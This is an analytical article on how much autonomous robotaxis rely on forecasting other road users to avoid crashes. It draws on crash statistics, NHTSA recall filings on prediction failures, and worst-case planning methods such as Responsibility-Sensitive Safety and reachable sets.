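The human benchmark counts both the initiator and the responder in a collision. Average drivers covering Waymo's miles would therefore have initiated about half (202) of the 404 expected intersection crashes and responded to someone else's mistake in the rest.

A fleet that never started a crash, but responded no better than people do, would have avoided 202. Waymo's cars avoided 389. So at least 187 of the avoided crashes, almost half, must be ones in which another driver would have made the first mistake. (Some real crashes involve more than two vehicles or mistakes by both drivers, so the split is approximate.)

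Obeying signals accounts for only part of the other half. In the fatal crashes that Scanlon and colleagues replayed, a third of the drivers who started an intersection crash had run a red light, and the rest had turned or crossed without priority. If the same proportions applied here, stopping at red lights would have prevented about 67 crashes, and waiting for a safe gap would have prevented about 135. Waiting for a safe gap usually requires only an easy forecast.

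The crashes that other drivers would have started are where anticipation could matter most. Even there, an autonomous vehicle has several advantages over the average driver that don't involve anticipation:

- It watches the road all the time. In the data that Abdel-Aty and Ding collected, inattention or poor driving behaviour was a factor in 19.8% of human crashes and 1.8% of crashes of vehicles with some automation.
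- Its sensors cover every direction at once, while a driver looking left for a gap can miss a car coming from the right.
- Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit.
- It can start braking sooner than a person can.

Small differences in speed and reaction time can determine whether a vehicle crashes, even without any forecasting. Suppose a car pulls out 14.5 m ahead and stops across the lane. An autonomous vehicle at 25 mph that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops just short of it. At 30 mph, the same vehicle hits the car at about 19 mph. A human driver at 25 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react hits it at the full 25 mph, because they reach the car before they start braking.

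Route choice is another possible explanation. The benchmark compares crashes per mile, not per turn. If the robotaxis make fewer unprotected left turns per mile than human drivers do, they will have fewer left-turn crashes even if their forecasts are no better.

Anticipation in the strict sense could therefore account for between almost none and about half of the 389 avoided crashes. The lower part of that range seems more likely, because Waymo's system avoided only two more emergencies than the attentive-driver model did in the replayed crashes. However, that comparison is too limited to rule out a larger role for anticipation.

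### Crashes that a forecast could hardly prevent

Waymo's cars still had roughly 182 injury crashes, of which 88 were front-to-rear. In most of those 88, another driver probably ran into the back of the robotaxi. Jang estimates that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit the car in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers as a whole, the two numbers are equal.

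Dividing the 88 crashes in that ratio gives about 9 in which the Waymo car hit someone and 79 in which it was hit. Average human drivers would have had about 85 of each. On this estimate, Waymo's cars hit others about 90% less often than human drivers would have, but other drivers hit them almost as often as they would have hit human drivers. Teoh and colleagues counted the two types separately and found 91% fewer crashes in which the Waymo car hit someone and 40% fewer in which it was hit, though the 40% reduction could be due to chance.

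Forecasting can do little to protect a stopped robotaxi from a speeding driver approaching from behind. Even if the robotaxi predicted two seconds ahead that the driver wouldn't stop, accelerating at 3 m/s² would move it only 1.5 m in the first second and 6 m in two. At a red light, that would also move it towards the cross traffic.

NHTSA's analysis shows how common such helpless positions are. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) sorted 1,437 crashes of automated cars, many of them very minor, from July 2021 to June 2025. It covered all operators and included cars with and without a safety driver.

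| Crash type | Share |
|---|---|
| Rear-end | 31% |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 21% |
| Backing and miscellaneous | 20% |
| Straight crossing paths | 4% |
| Turn across another's path | 3% |
| Turn into another's path | 2% |

The three crash types that depend most on forecasting crossing or turning traffic make up 9% of crashes. In 94% of the same-direction sideswipes, the other vehicle hit the automated one. About three-quarters of the automated vehicles without a safety driver in these cases had stopped, parked or pulled up for a passenger.

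In one crash report that Espeland quotes, a robotaxi had stopped at the kerb to let out a passenger, who opened the rear door into the path of a passing SUV. A forecast of the SUV's path could at most have prompted a warning to the passenger. In another report, a robotaxi was waiting in a car park for a rider, with its hazard lights on, when a car reversed out of a space and into its side.

In a third report, a vehicle with a test operator on board stopped for a car that was backing up. When the car kept coming, the operator took over and reversed too, but the car still hit the front of the vehicle and then drove away. The operator had clearly anticipated the collision but could not get out of the way in time.

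Jang found that when two vehicles collided on straight crossing paths at a junction, driverless vehicles were stationary in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human-driven vehicles. When one vehicle turned into the other's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. Some of the driverless vehicles may have stopped because they correctly forecast a conflict, but the other driver hit them anyway. Such a collision counts as a failure in crash statistics, even though stopping may have made it much milder.

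### What data would separate the explanations

Timing data would be the most direct evidence of whether anticipation helps robotaxis avoid crashes. For each close call at a junction, an operator could publish when the other road user began the manoeuvre, when the predictor first gave it a high probability and when the robotaxi began to slow. If the robotaxi often slowed before the manoeuvre began, anticipation would explain some of the avoided crashes, whereas if it nearly always slowed just afterwards, the explanation would be early recognition and quick braking. The operator would also have to count the times when the robotaxi slowed and nothing happened, because a car that slows for every road user will sometimes slow before a dangerous manoeuvre without having predicted it.

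An operator could also replay those close calls in simulation with a cruder predictor, such as one that assumes everyone keeps a constant speed and direction, while leaving the sensors, planner and brakes unchanged. The number of extra crashes would show how many the better forecasts prevent in these situations. This would work only if the simulated drivers reacted realistically to the robotaxi.

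Comparing software versions on the road would be more realistic, but crashes are too rare for a reliable comparison. This is why Waymo combines all versions in its results. If a new predictor halved the rate of intersection injury crashes, the old version would have about 15 such crashes in 271 million miles and the new one 7 or 8 in the same distance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hard braking and near misses happen far more often, so comparing those could show a difference sooner.

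Researchers could more easily work out how much of the 96% reduction comes from speed and route choice. Operators already record how fast their cars approach each junction and how many unprotected left turns they make. With the same figures for human drivers on those streets, researchers could compare crashes per turn at similar speeds.

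## Crashes and recalls in which a forecast was wrong

Recall filings sometimes describe what an autonomous vehicle expected another driver to do, which crash statistics don't record. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to describe it to NHTSA in a Part 573 report. NHTSA publishes these reports, but the manufacturer writes them and has an interest in making the crash look like a freak event. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, which the company has often installed before it files the report.

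### A left turn in San Francisco

On June 3, 2022, a driverless Cruise car was making an unprotected left turn in San Francisco. An oncoming vehicle was traveling at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The problem resembled that of the silver car in the opening example, but the clue to what the vehicle would do was its lane instead of its indicator.

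NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) gives Cruise's account of the crash. The Cruise car forecast that the other vehicle would turn right, directly into its path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision, and the car stopped in the intersection. The other vehicle then left the turning lane, drove straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear. *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* (Shepardson, 2022) reports that the crash injured two people.

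Cruise argued that the forecast was reasonable because the other vehicle was in the right-turn lane, but that vehicle's speed suggested it would not turn. On a curve with a 10 m radius, a car cornering very hard (7 m/s²) can go only about 19 mph, and slowing to that speed from 40 mph takes 18 m of hard braking. A car still going 40 mph less than 18 m from the corner therefore can't make the turn.

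Speed is also useful evidence farther from the corner. Suppose the lane alone makes a right turn 95% likely, and drivers going straight are 50 times as likely as drivers about to turn to still be doing 40 mph 30 m from the corner (illustrative numbers). By Bayes' rule, the probability that a vehicle seen at that speed and distance will turn is then 28%. The filing doesn't include the other vehicle's distance when the Cruise car made its forecast, so it is unclear whether the vehicle's speed could have ruled out the turn in time.

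It is also unclear when the other driver decided to go straight. The driver may have intended to all along, or may have swerved out of the turning lane because a car had just stopped ahead, in which case the braking helped make the forecast wrong.

The police found the other driver most at fault, but Cruise stopped its fleet from making unprotected left turns and shrank its service area. It gradually resumed the turns after a software update on July 6. Cruise concluded that the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. The filing says only that the update improved the system's predictions "in various ways". Cruise called its report voluntary, but Shepardson reports that NHTSA said the law required it.

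### One crash in 123,560 turns

Cruise reported one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns, which shows that the fault rarely caused a crash. But one event is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from one in 22,000 turns to one in 4.9 million.

Even a low rate per turn adds up across a fleet. At ten unprotected left turns a day, one robotaxi would take about 34 years to make 123,560 of them, while a fleet of 1,000 would take about 12 days.

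The denominator is also too broad to measure how good the forecasts were, because it includes turns at empty junctions, where there was nothing to forecast. If, for illustration, one turn in a thousand involved a fast vehicle in a turn-only lane, there were about 124 such turns and one crash. The numerator leaves out other kinds of left-turn crash, as well as every wrong forecast that did no harm because the other driver braked or the gap was large enough.

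Cruise gave no equivalent figure for human drivers, so the rate can't show whether its cars turned left more safely than people do.

### The car that stopped

On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas hit a car that had been creeping out of a driveway, which is hard to tell apart from a car pulling out. The robotaxi predicted that the car would keep going, so it slowed and steered right, Zoox told Shepardson. The car stopped to let it pass, and the robotaxi braked hard but still hit it. Nobody was hurt.

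In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox says that above 40 mph its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a car in this position would enter the robotaxi's lane. The confidence matters as much as the error, because a planner's response depends on how probable an outcome is as well as on which outcome is most likely.

Suppose a robotaxi can either brake in its lane or steer to pass behind another car, and steering avoids a collision only if the car keeps moving. If the predictor gives an 80% chance that the car will pull out, steering carries a one-in-five risk of a collision, so the planner should brake. If the predictor gives 99.99%, steering looks safe. If the car then stops, both forecasts favoured the wrong outcome, but only the second would have led the robotaxi to steer towards the car.

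A forecast that gives the car an 80% chance of not stopping isn't in itself a mistake if the car stops. At 99.99%, the same outcome is strong evidence of overconfidence, unless the fleet had made thousands of similar forecasts. Zoox did not publish the probability. NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025), the regulator's letter acknowledging the recall, shortens the description of the defect to "an inaccurate prediction", omitting the most useful detail in the filing.

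Zoox doesn't explain why the fault appeared only above 40 mph. One likely reason is that a fast vehicle has to brake before it can see what the other car will do. From 45 mph, an emergency stop takes about 39 m, and watching the creeping car for one more second adds another 20 m. At 25 mph, the stop and the extra second together take only about 26 m.

Zoox suspended its driverless service after the crash. Two days later, after simulations had pointed to the 40 mph limit, it resumed driving on slower roads. By April 17 it had updated all 270 vehicles with the affected software, including test vehicles with safety drivers. The filing doesn't say whether the update made the forecasts more accurate, less confident or both.

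### A bus, a towed truck and a pedestrian

Some forecasts are wrong about movement already in plain view. On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco, at about 10 mph according to The Robot Report. The bus had pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, and the car at first detected both sections of the bus. As the bus straightened in the lane, the rear section hid the front one.

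According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car's software assumed that the hidden front section of the bus was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. But the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late.

The software gave more weight to its estimate of something it could no longer detect than to the slowing rear section of the bus directly in front of it. Keeping track of hidden road users is normally a good idea, but here a much simpler predictor that followed only the rear of the bus might have prevented the crash. A software release in January had introduced the fault, and Cruise updated its 300 cars two days after the collision.

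On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was in the centre turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the next lane, where a Waymo car coming up behind hit it at low relative speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) states that Waymo's software may have incorrectly predicted the motion of a vehicle towed in this way. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to the persistent mismatch between the directions the two trucks were facing.

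Neither account gives the path the car predicted, but such a mismatch could produce a wrong forecast. If a truck moves straight down the road at 10 m/s while pointing 20° to one side, a predictor that projects its path in the direction it points would place it almost 7 m to the side after two seconds, or about two lanes away. The forecast would show the lane ahead clearing while the truck still blocked it.

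The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Two cars with identical software are much more likely to make the same mistake than two human drivers are. The recalled software dated back to March 2022, so the fault may have gone unnoticed for 21 months, until a car encountered a truck that triggered it. Waymo began installing a fix on 444 vehicles nine days after the crashes and finished in January.

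In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, wrongly forecast the path of Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. The car hit and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was more than enough time for an emergency stop.

The software kept reclassifying the object as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that the object was steadily crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It predicted the collision only 1.2 seconds ahead, and a feature meant to prevent needless braking then delayed its response by one second. The safety operator, who could have braked, had been looking at a phone.

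Several things besides the forecast therefore failed in Tempe. But a predictor that kept the object's earlier positions and extended the line through them would probably have detected the danger in time, without identifying the object or inferring what the person intended.

### Braking for somebody behind

Wrong forecasts can also cause crashes by making a vehicle brake unnecessarily. In December 2022, NHTSA began investigating three crashes involving Cruise cars with safety drivers. In each, the Cruise car braked hard as another road user approached quickly from behind, and was rear-ended.

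Cruise eventually recalled all 1,194 of its US vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) lists three possible causes: a wrong forecast of the path of the road user behind, less precise sensing at very close range, and a response to a supposed danger ahead that was unrelated to the road user behind. The report doesn't link these causes to individual crashes, so the crashes can't all be counted as failures of prediction.

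Zoox describes two similar crashes from April 2024, both involving test vehicles with safety drivers. In Las Vegas, a Zoox vehicle braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was speeding up to overtake hit it from behind. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes approached fast and crossed behind the Zoox vehicle from left to right. The software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle.

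Braking in San Francisco would have been a doubtful response even if the forecast had been right, because it makes a collision from behind more likely. A planner needs to account for the direction of a predicted collision as well as its probability.

Both companies disputed how serious the problem was. Cruise gave NHTSA data indicating that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do, and Zoox argued that neither of its crashes revealed a defect. Both filed recalls after NHTSA pressed them.

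### Junction failures of another kind

Zoox's second recall of May 2025 followed a crash at a junction, but the recall describes a detection fault. A robotaxi in San Francisco was slowing to turn right while an e-scooter rider came up beside it in the kerb lane. According to the crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the robotaxi braked to a stop as the rider began to enter the junction, and the rider hit its right rear side and fell.

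The robotaxi then started to move again with the rider lying next to it. It did not touch the rider, whose minor injuries came from the first impact. Below 0.5 m/s, the software could lose track of a person lying at certain places right beside the vehicle (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, 2025), and it could not then forecast that person's movements.

The accounts differ on whether the robotaxi was moving when the scooter hit it. According to the filing and the crash report, it was stopped, but *Amazon’s Zoox Issues Second Software Recall This Month After San Francisco Crash* (Singh, 2025) quotes the company as saying that the robotaxi was turning at low speed. If it had already begun to turn across the rider's path, an earlier forecast that the rider would go straight might have prevented the crash. The filing doesn't mention this possibility.

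In December 2025, Zoox recalled 332 vehicles because they had crossed lane lines needlessly at or near intersections. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) counts 62 cases between late August and early December, none of which led to a collision. The causes included sudden changes of route, double-parked vehicles that the software had mislabelled, and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. Some of the robotaxis stopped in front of an oncoming lane, where safety depended on whether human drivers could forecast what the robotaxi would do.

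**School buses.** US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then set off again too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this partly to prediction.

Waymo's cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the release, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. The forecast triggered the move, but the rule about school buses should have overridden it. Waymo's remedy was to rank staying stopped above moving out of the way. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

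The update, which Waymo finished installing on November 17, 2025, evidently did not fully solve the problem. NHTSA has opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes school officials who described a car that passed a bus while a student was still in the road, then drove through a crosswalk and an intersection where everybody else had stopped.

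Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the incidents after the fix, so they may be unrelated to prediction. Still, obeying the school bus rule requires some early recognition. In its first investigation, NHTSA also asked about cars that passed a bus whose stop arm was only beginning to extend.

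**Police directing traffic.** Waymo's November 2026 recall over intersections where traffic is directed by hand has less to do with forecasts. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recall covers all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, some of which had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo finished installing the update on November 6, about two weeks before it announced the recall.

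A police officer's order to stop still applies when a passing lorry hides the officer, so the car has to remember the order and give it priority over the traffic light. Even a perfect forecast of where every other vehicle was going would not show whether the car had permission to move, though it might still have prevented the collision. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, raises a harder case, in which the person waving the car through a red light isn't a police officer and the car has to judge whether to obey.

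### Causes without rates

The filings are good evidence of how forecasts go wrong, because the companies had the vehicles' logs and could rerun the events in simulation. They suggest that forecasting further ahead would not have been the main fix. The bus was already slowing, the pickup was already travelling at an angle, and the vehicle in San Francisco was going very fast for a right turn. In each of these cases, the software seems to have relied too much on how such vehicles normally behave and too little on the vehicle's actual motion. In the driveway crash, the car's creeping motion gave little indication of what it would do next, so the software should have assigned less confidence to its forecast.

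They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. The table lists the four robotaxi recalls in which a wrong forecast led directly to a crash.

| Recall | Vehicles recalled | Crashes reported | Time from first crash to completed update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn | 80 | 1 | 33 days |
| Cruise, articulated bus | 300 | 1 | 2 days |
| Waymo, towed truck | 444 | 2 | 32 days |
| Zoox, driveway | 270 | 1 | 9 days |

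A recall covers every vehicle that had the software, so a larger recall doesn't mean a more common fault. The four recalls also don't show how many forecasting faults there were, because a company has little reason to file when a wrong forecast leads only to a sharp stop. Where another driver was clearly to blame, the company may never publish what its own car had forecast. Other cases are still open, including a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating, and it is too early to say whether that crash was a forecasting failure.

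Fleet crash rates don't fill the gap, because nobody outside the companies knows what share of those crashes began with a wrong forecast.

The same shortage of numbers makes it hard to confirm on the road that a fix has worked. If Cruise's update had changed nothing, and the true rate was one crash in 123,560 unprotected left turns, the fleet would still have had a better-than-even chance of making its next 80,000 without another such crash. The chance of a crash-free run would have fallen below 5% only after about 370,000 turns. Cruise said in its report, filed less than eight weeks after the update, that the scenario would not recur. It had brought unprotected left turns back only gradually, so it probably based that conclusion on its own simulations and analysis.

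## Relying less on forecasts: worst-case planning and announced intentions

Zoox's robotaxi hit a creeping car because its software predicted with too much confidence that the car would keep moving. If the planner had also left room for the car to stop, the wrong forecast would have mattered much less. Worst-case planning leaves room for anything that nearby road users could reasonably do, however unlikely, so it doesn't need probabilities. Another approach replaces the forecast with an announcement, which a vehicle sends by radio, of what it is about to do.

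The case for worst-case planning is strongest for rare, very bad events and for drivers who haven't decided what to do, because these are the hardest to predict. A rule that covers every outcome handles both, and engineers can prove that it works under stated assumptions. The alternative, gathering evidence by driving, is slow. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, calculate that showing a system causes only one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that the count would restart after every change to the planning software. Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles are less than 1% of that.

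### A safe distance with no probabilities

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS requires that the vehicle never cause a crash, and that it make up for other people's reasonable mistakes where it can. The rules don't guarantee absolute safety, because a car with traffic on all sides can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

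The simplest rule covers following another car. The front car might brake as hard as it reasonably could, and the car behind might even be accelerating when that happens. The distance that still prevents a collision is

safe distance = *v* × *t* + ½ × *a* × *t*² + (*v* + *a* × *t*)² ÷ (2 × *b*) − *u*² ÷ (2 × *B*)

where *v* is the speed of the rear car, *u* the speed of the front car, *t* the rear car's response time and *a* its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at *b* or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than *B*. (If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.)

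Suppose both cars are travelling at 40 mph, the rear car responds in half a second, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 7 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 8.9 m at its original speed during the response time, 0.3 m more because it is accelerating, and 25.5 m while braking. The front car needs 20.0 m to stop. The safe distance is therefore 14.7 m, or about 0.8 seconds of driving at 40 mph.

When the gap shrinks to this distance, the rear car has to respond, and the formula ensures that it can still stop in time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to prove that this part of RSS rules out collisions under the model's assumptions.

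The result depends on the limits chosen. If the front car could stop instantly, the safe distance would be 34.7 m, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that assuming this would prevent a normal flow of traffic. If *B* is too low, a driver who brakes harder than expected can cause a crash despite the proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, which would in effect be a public decision about how badly other drivers may be expected to behave.

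Drivers often leave less room than this when they cut in. The median gap they left in front of Waymo's cars was 7.6 m, about half the safe distance in the example. RSS holds a driver responsible for a dangerous cut-in, but the ego vehicle must still avoid the crash if it can do so without causing another.

### Right of way at a junction

At a junction, RSS gives one route priority over the other. Two vehicles on crossing routes are at a safe distance if the one without priority can stop before it enters the other's route. They are also at a safe distance if one is ahead and the other can stop behind it, or if they can't reach the same spot at the same time.

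Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that "right of way is given, not taken". For example, a green light gives the ego vehicle priority over traffic facing a red one, but doesn't permit it to drive into a car already stuck in the junction.

Suppose the ego vehicle has a green light and a car approaches from the side at 40 mph. RSS might allow the car's driver one second to respond, during which the car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and then expect the driver to brake at 4 m/s². The car can then stop within 68 m. If it still isn't braking one second after coming within 68 m of the ego vehicle's lane, it is 50 m away and will arrive in 2.8 seconds. The ego vehicle now has to avoid it and, if traveling at 40 mph, has one second before it must brake hard.

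This rule still uses a very simple forecast. To choose an evasive manoeuvre, the ego vehicle assumes that the other car will keep its present acceleration. The forecast will sometimes be wrong, because a driver 50 m away could still stop by braking at 3.2 m/s².

If another vehicle's route is unclear, the ego vehicle has to satisfy the rules for every route that vehicle might take. In the opening example, the planner would have to allow for the silver car turning right or going straight, whatever its indicator showed. The ego vehicle would wait, as it did with an 80% forecast, but the planner wouldn't have to estimate a probability.

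### Everything another road user could do

RSS uses formulas for particular kinds of conflict. A more general method computes a reachable set, which contains every position that a road user could occupy at a given time. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, start with physics. If a car can accelerate in any direction at up to 8 m/s², its centre must lie within a circle around the point it would reach at constant speed and direction. For pedestrians they assume up to 1 m/s² and a top speed of 2 m/s. Their limits give these distances, ignoring measurement error:

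| Time ahead | Radius of the circle for a car | Furthest that a standing pedestrian could get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 s | 16 m | 2 m |
| 3 s | 36 m | 4 m |

A circle with a radius of 36 m would block most junctions, so the method then uses traffic law to shrink the area. By default, it assumes that drivers stay on the road, don't drive against the traffic, give way where they should and exceed the speed limit by no more than 20%. The planner accepts a path only if the ego vehicle would never be where another road user could be at the same moment under these assumptions. The method also adds imaginary road users at the edge of what the sensors can see.

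The effect on a left turn depends on what the oncoming car is doing. Suppose that car is travelling at the 40 mph limit, and the ego vehicle needs 3.7 seconds to turn, the average for a turn across two lanes. Under the default limits, the oncoming car could speed up to 48 mph and cover 77 m in that time. The ego vehicle therefore needs a gap of about 4.3 seconds instead of 3.7, plus a safety margin. Human drivers' critical gaps in the 30-site study were 4.3 to 5.1 seconds, so planning for this worst case is hardly more cautious than ordinary driving.

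A standing car that has priority is a bigger obstacle, because it could accelerate at full power and cover about 43 m in those 3.7 seconds. A planner that relied only on reachable sets would have to wait for any such car within 43 m, even if its driver was clearly waiting to turn left too.

### What the proof assumes

These methods guarantee "legal safety", meaning the ego vehicle doesn't cause a crash as long as others follow the assumed rules. The guarantee also requires that the sensors detect everyone in view and that measurement errors stay within known limits. The oncoming vehicle in the Cruise crash broke two of the assumed rules by travelling at 1.6 times the speed limit and going straight from a turning lane.

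Koschi and Althoff tested how often such assumptions fail. In March 2019, a BMW test car made four trips along a 17 km route near Munich while their software predicted the surrounding traffic. The software had to relax its assumptions in these shares of observations:

| Assumption | Share of observations in which it failed |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles exceed the speed limit by at most 20% | 0.2% |
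| Motor vehicles stay in permitted lanes | 2.3% |
| Pedestrians move no faster than 2 m/s | 5.8% |
| Pedestrians accelerate at no more than 1 m/s² | 6.9% |
| Cyclists stay in permitted lanes | 31.1% |

Most of these failures came from measurement errors or gaps in the map rather than bad behaviour, but the guarantee fails in either case. When the software observes a violation, it drops or loosens the assumption for that road user, which makes the reachable set larger. This helps much more with a driver who has been speeding for several seconds than with a child who suddenly runs into the road at 3 m/s, which is faster than the software assumes by default.

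Not causing a crash is also a weaker aim than preventing one. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing with a red signal. Under RSS, a vehicle with a green light may pass at normal speed, and it isn't responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop. A planner with a good forecast might slow the vehicle if the pedestrian was walking towards the kerb. RSS also doesn't require a vehicle to move out of the way of a car approaching fast from behind.

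### The freezing robot

The main objection to worst-case planning is that a vehicle that avoids every path other road users could take may have nowhere left to go. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described this "freezing robot" problem for robots moving through crowds. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours.

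*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everybody would otherwise walk. If several people approach side by side, their paths leave no gap, even though they would make room for the robot. People get through crowds because they adjust to one another, and a robot that treats people's paths as fixed can't take advantage of this.

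Trautman tested the idea in 488 runs in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A planner that modelled people and the robot as making room for each other did about as well as a human operating the robot remotely, at densities of nearly one person per square metre. A planner that didn't model this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, partly because sudden evasive moves are dangerous. The robot was far slower than a car, so these figures don't apply to roads, but the same problem arises there. *Don't double it* (2026) warns that worst-case assumptions about hidden traffic can cause deadlock in dense traffic and make an autonomous vehicle hard for others to predict.

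RSS avoids some of this by relying on other drivers to brake. A vehicle without priority may pull out if the approaching driver can stop in time. With the same one-second response and 4 m/s² of braking, a driver at 25 mph needs 34 m to stop, so the ego vehicle could pull out with a gap of only three seconds, less than half the gap that guidelines for human drivers allow for a left turn. RSS keeps traffic moving here by assuming that the other driver is paying attention, but that driver may be looking at a phone.

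### Forecasts within a worst-case limit

A planner can also combine the two methods, using forecasts of what others will probably do to choose a path and following it only if a worst-case check allows it. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) pairs each planned path with a fail-safe one, usually a stop, that must avoid everything in the worst-case prediction. *SanDRA* (2025) narrows down the options using the most likely paths and rules out unsafe ones using reachable sets.

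The check works step by step. The vehicle starts with a safe way to stop, and it begins a new manoeuvre only if another safe stop will be available at the next step. If the planner can't find one, the vehicle carries out the stop it has already checked. A wrong forecast then causes a delay or hard braking, but not a collision, provided the assumptions hold.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of such a check in critical city situations recorded in real traffic. The vehicle followed only safe paths, even when its main planner ignored all other road users. Althoff, one of the researchers, told the team's university, TUM (2020), that the check had not worsened driving performance in simulation. Koschi and Althoff also usually found a safe path in the BMW test, failing in only a few situations.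 In one, the software didn't know that an oncoming vehicle had to give way, so it allowed for that vehicle crossing the BMW's lane. But they calculated the paths after the drives, so the BMW never followed them. This is weak evidence about freezing, which depends on how other drivers respond to a hesitant vehicle.

The choice of fail-safe manoeuvre also matters. From 40 mph, a stop takes about 3 seconds at 7 m/s² and 5 seconds at 4 m/s², including a half-second delay. The prediction has to cover the whole stop, and reachable sets grow quickly with time, so a planner limited to gentle stops will reject more paths. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

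The worst-case check alone can't prevent freezing. A forecast may suggest that an oncoming driver will let the ego vehicle through, but a strict check will still rule out the turn if the driver could lawfully keep going. The planner then has to wait, relax the assumption or edge forward to see whether the driver responds.

### What vehicles can announce

Vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radio can provide information that no sensor can collect. According to the US Department of Transportation (USDOT), it can reveal a developing threat hundreds of yards away, often when neither the driver nor the car's own sensors can detect it. At 40 mph, a car 200 yards away is about ten seconds from the ego vehicle, which is longer than the four to six seconds of forecast that a left turn needs. A car hidden behind a bus can also send a message.

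But most V2V messages don't announce an intention. The basic ones give a vehicle's position and speed, so the receiver still has to predict what the vehicle will do. Other messages pass on what a vehicle's or roadside unit's sensors have detected, which can include pedestrians who carry no radio. Only a third kind contains the sender's planned path. *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) reports that sharing planned paths is optional or still under discussion in US and European standards.

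Two V2V systems warn human drivers of dangers at junctions. Left Turn Assist warns against turning in front of an oncoming vehicle, and Intersection Movement Assist warns against entering a junction when a collision is likely. Roadside transmitters can also send the state of the traffic lights and warn of a probable red-light violation. An autonomous vehicle could use the same data without having to recognise the lights by camera.

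### A test of shared plans on a motorway

Molina-Masegosa and colleagues simulated a 5 km motorway with three lanes in each direction. When a vehicle could not change lane because another was in the way, it sent that vehicle a request. The other vehicle then slowed at 2 m/s² for one second, which opens about 9 m of extra space over five seconds. The lane change succeeded only if traffic developed roughly as the first vehicle had predicted.

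In the baseline, each vehicle planned as if its nearest neighbours would keep a constant speed. With intention sharing, it had almost exact information about the plans of the vehicles up to 500 m ahead and those immediately behind.

| Traffic | Successful lane changes, baseline | Successful lane changes, shared plans |
|---|---|---|
| 15 vehicles per km per lane | 57% | 85% |
| 25 vehicles per km per lane | 41% | 79% |
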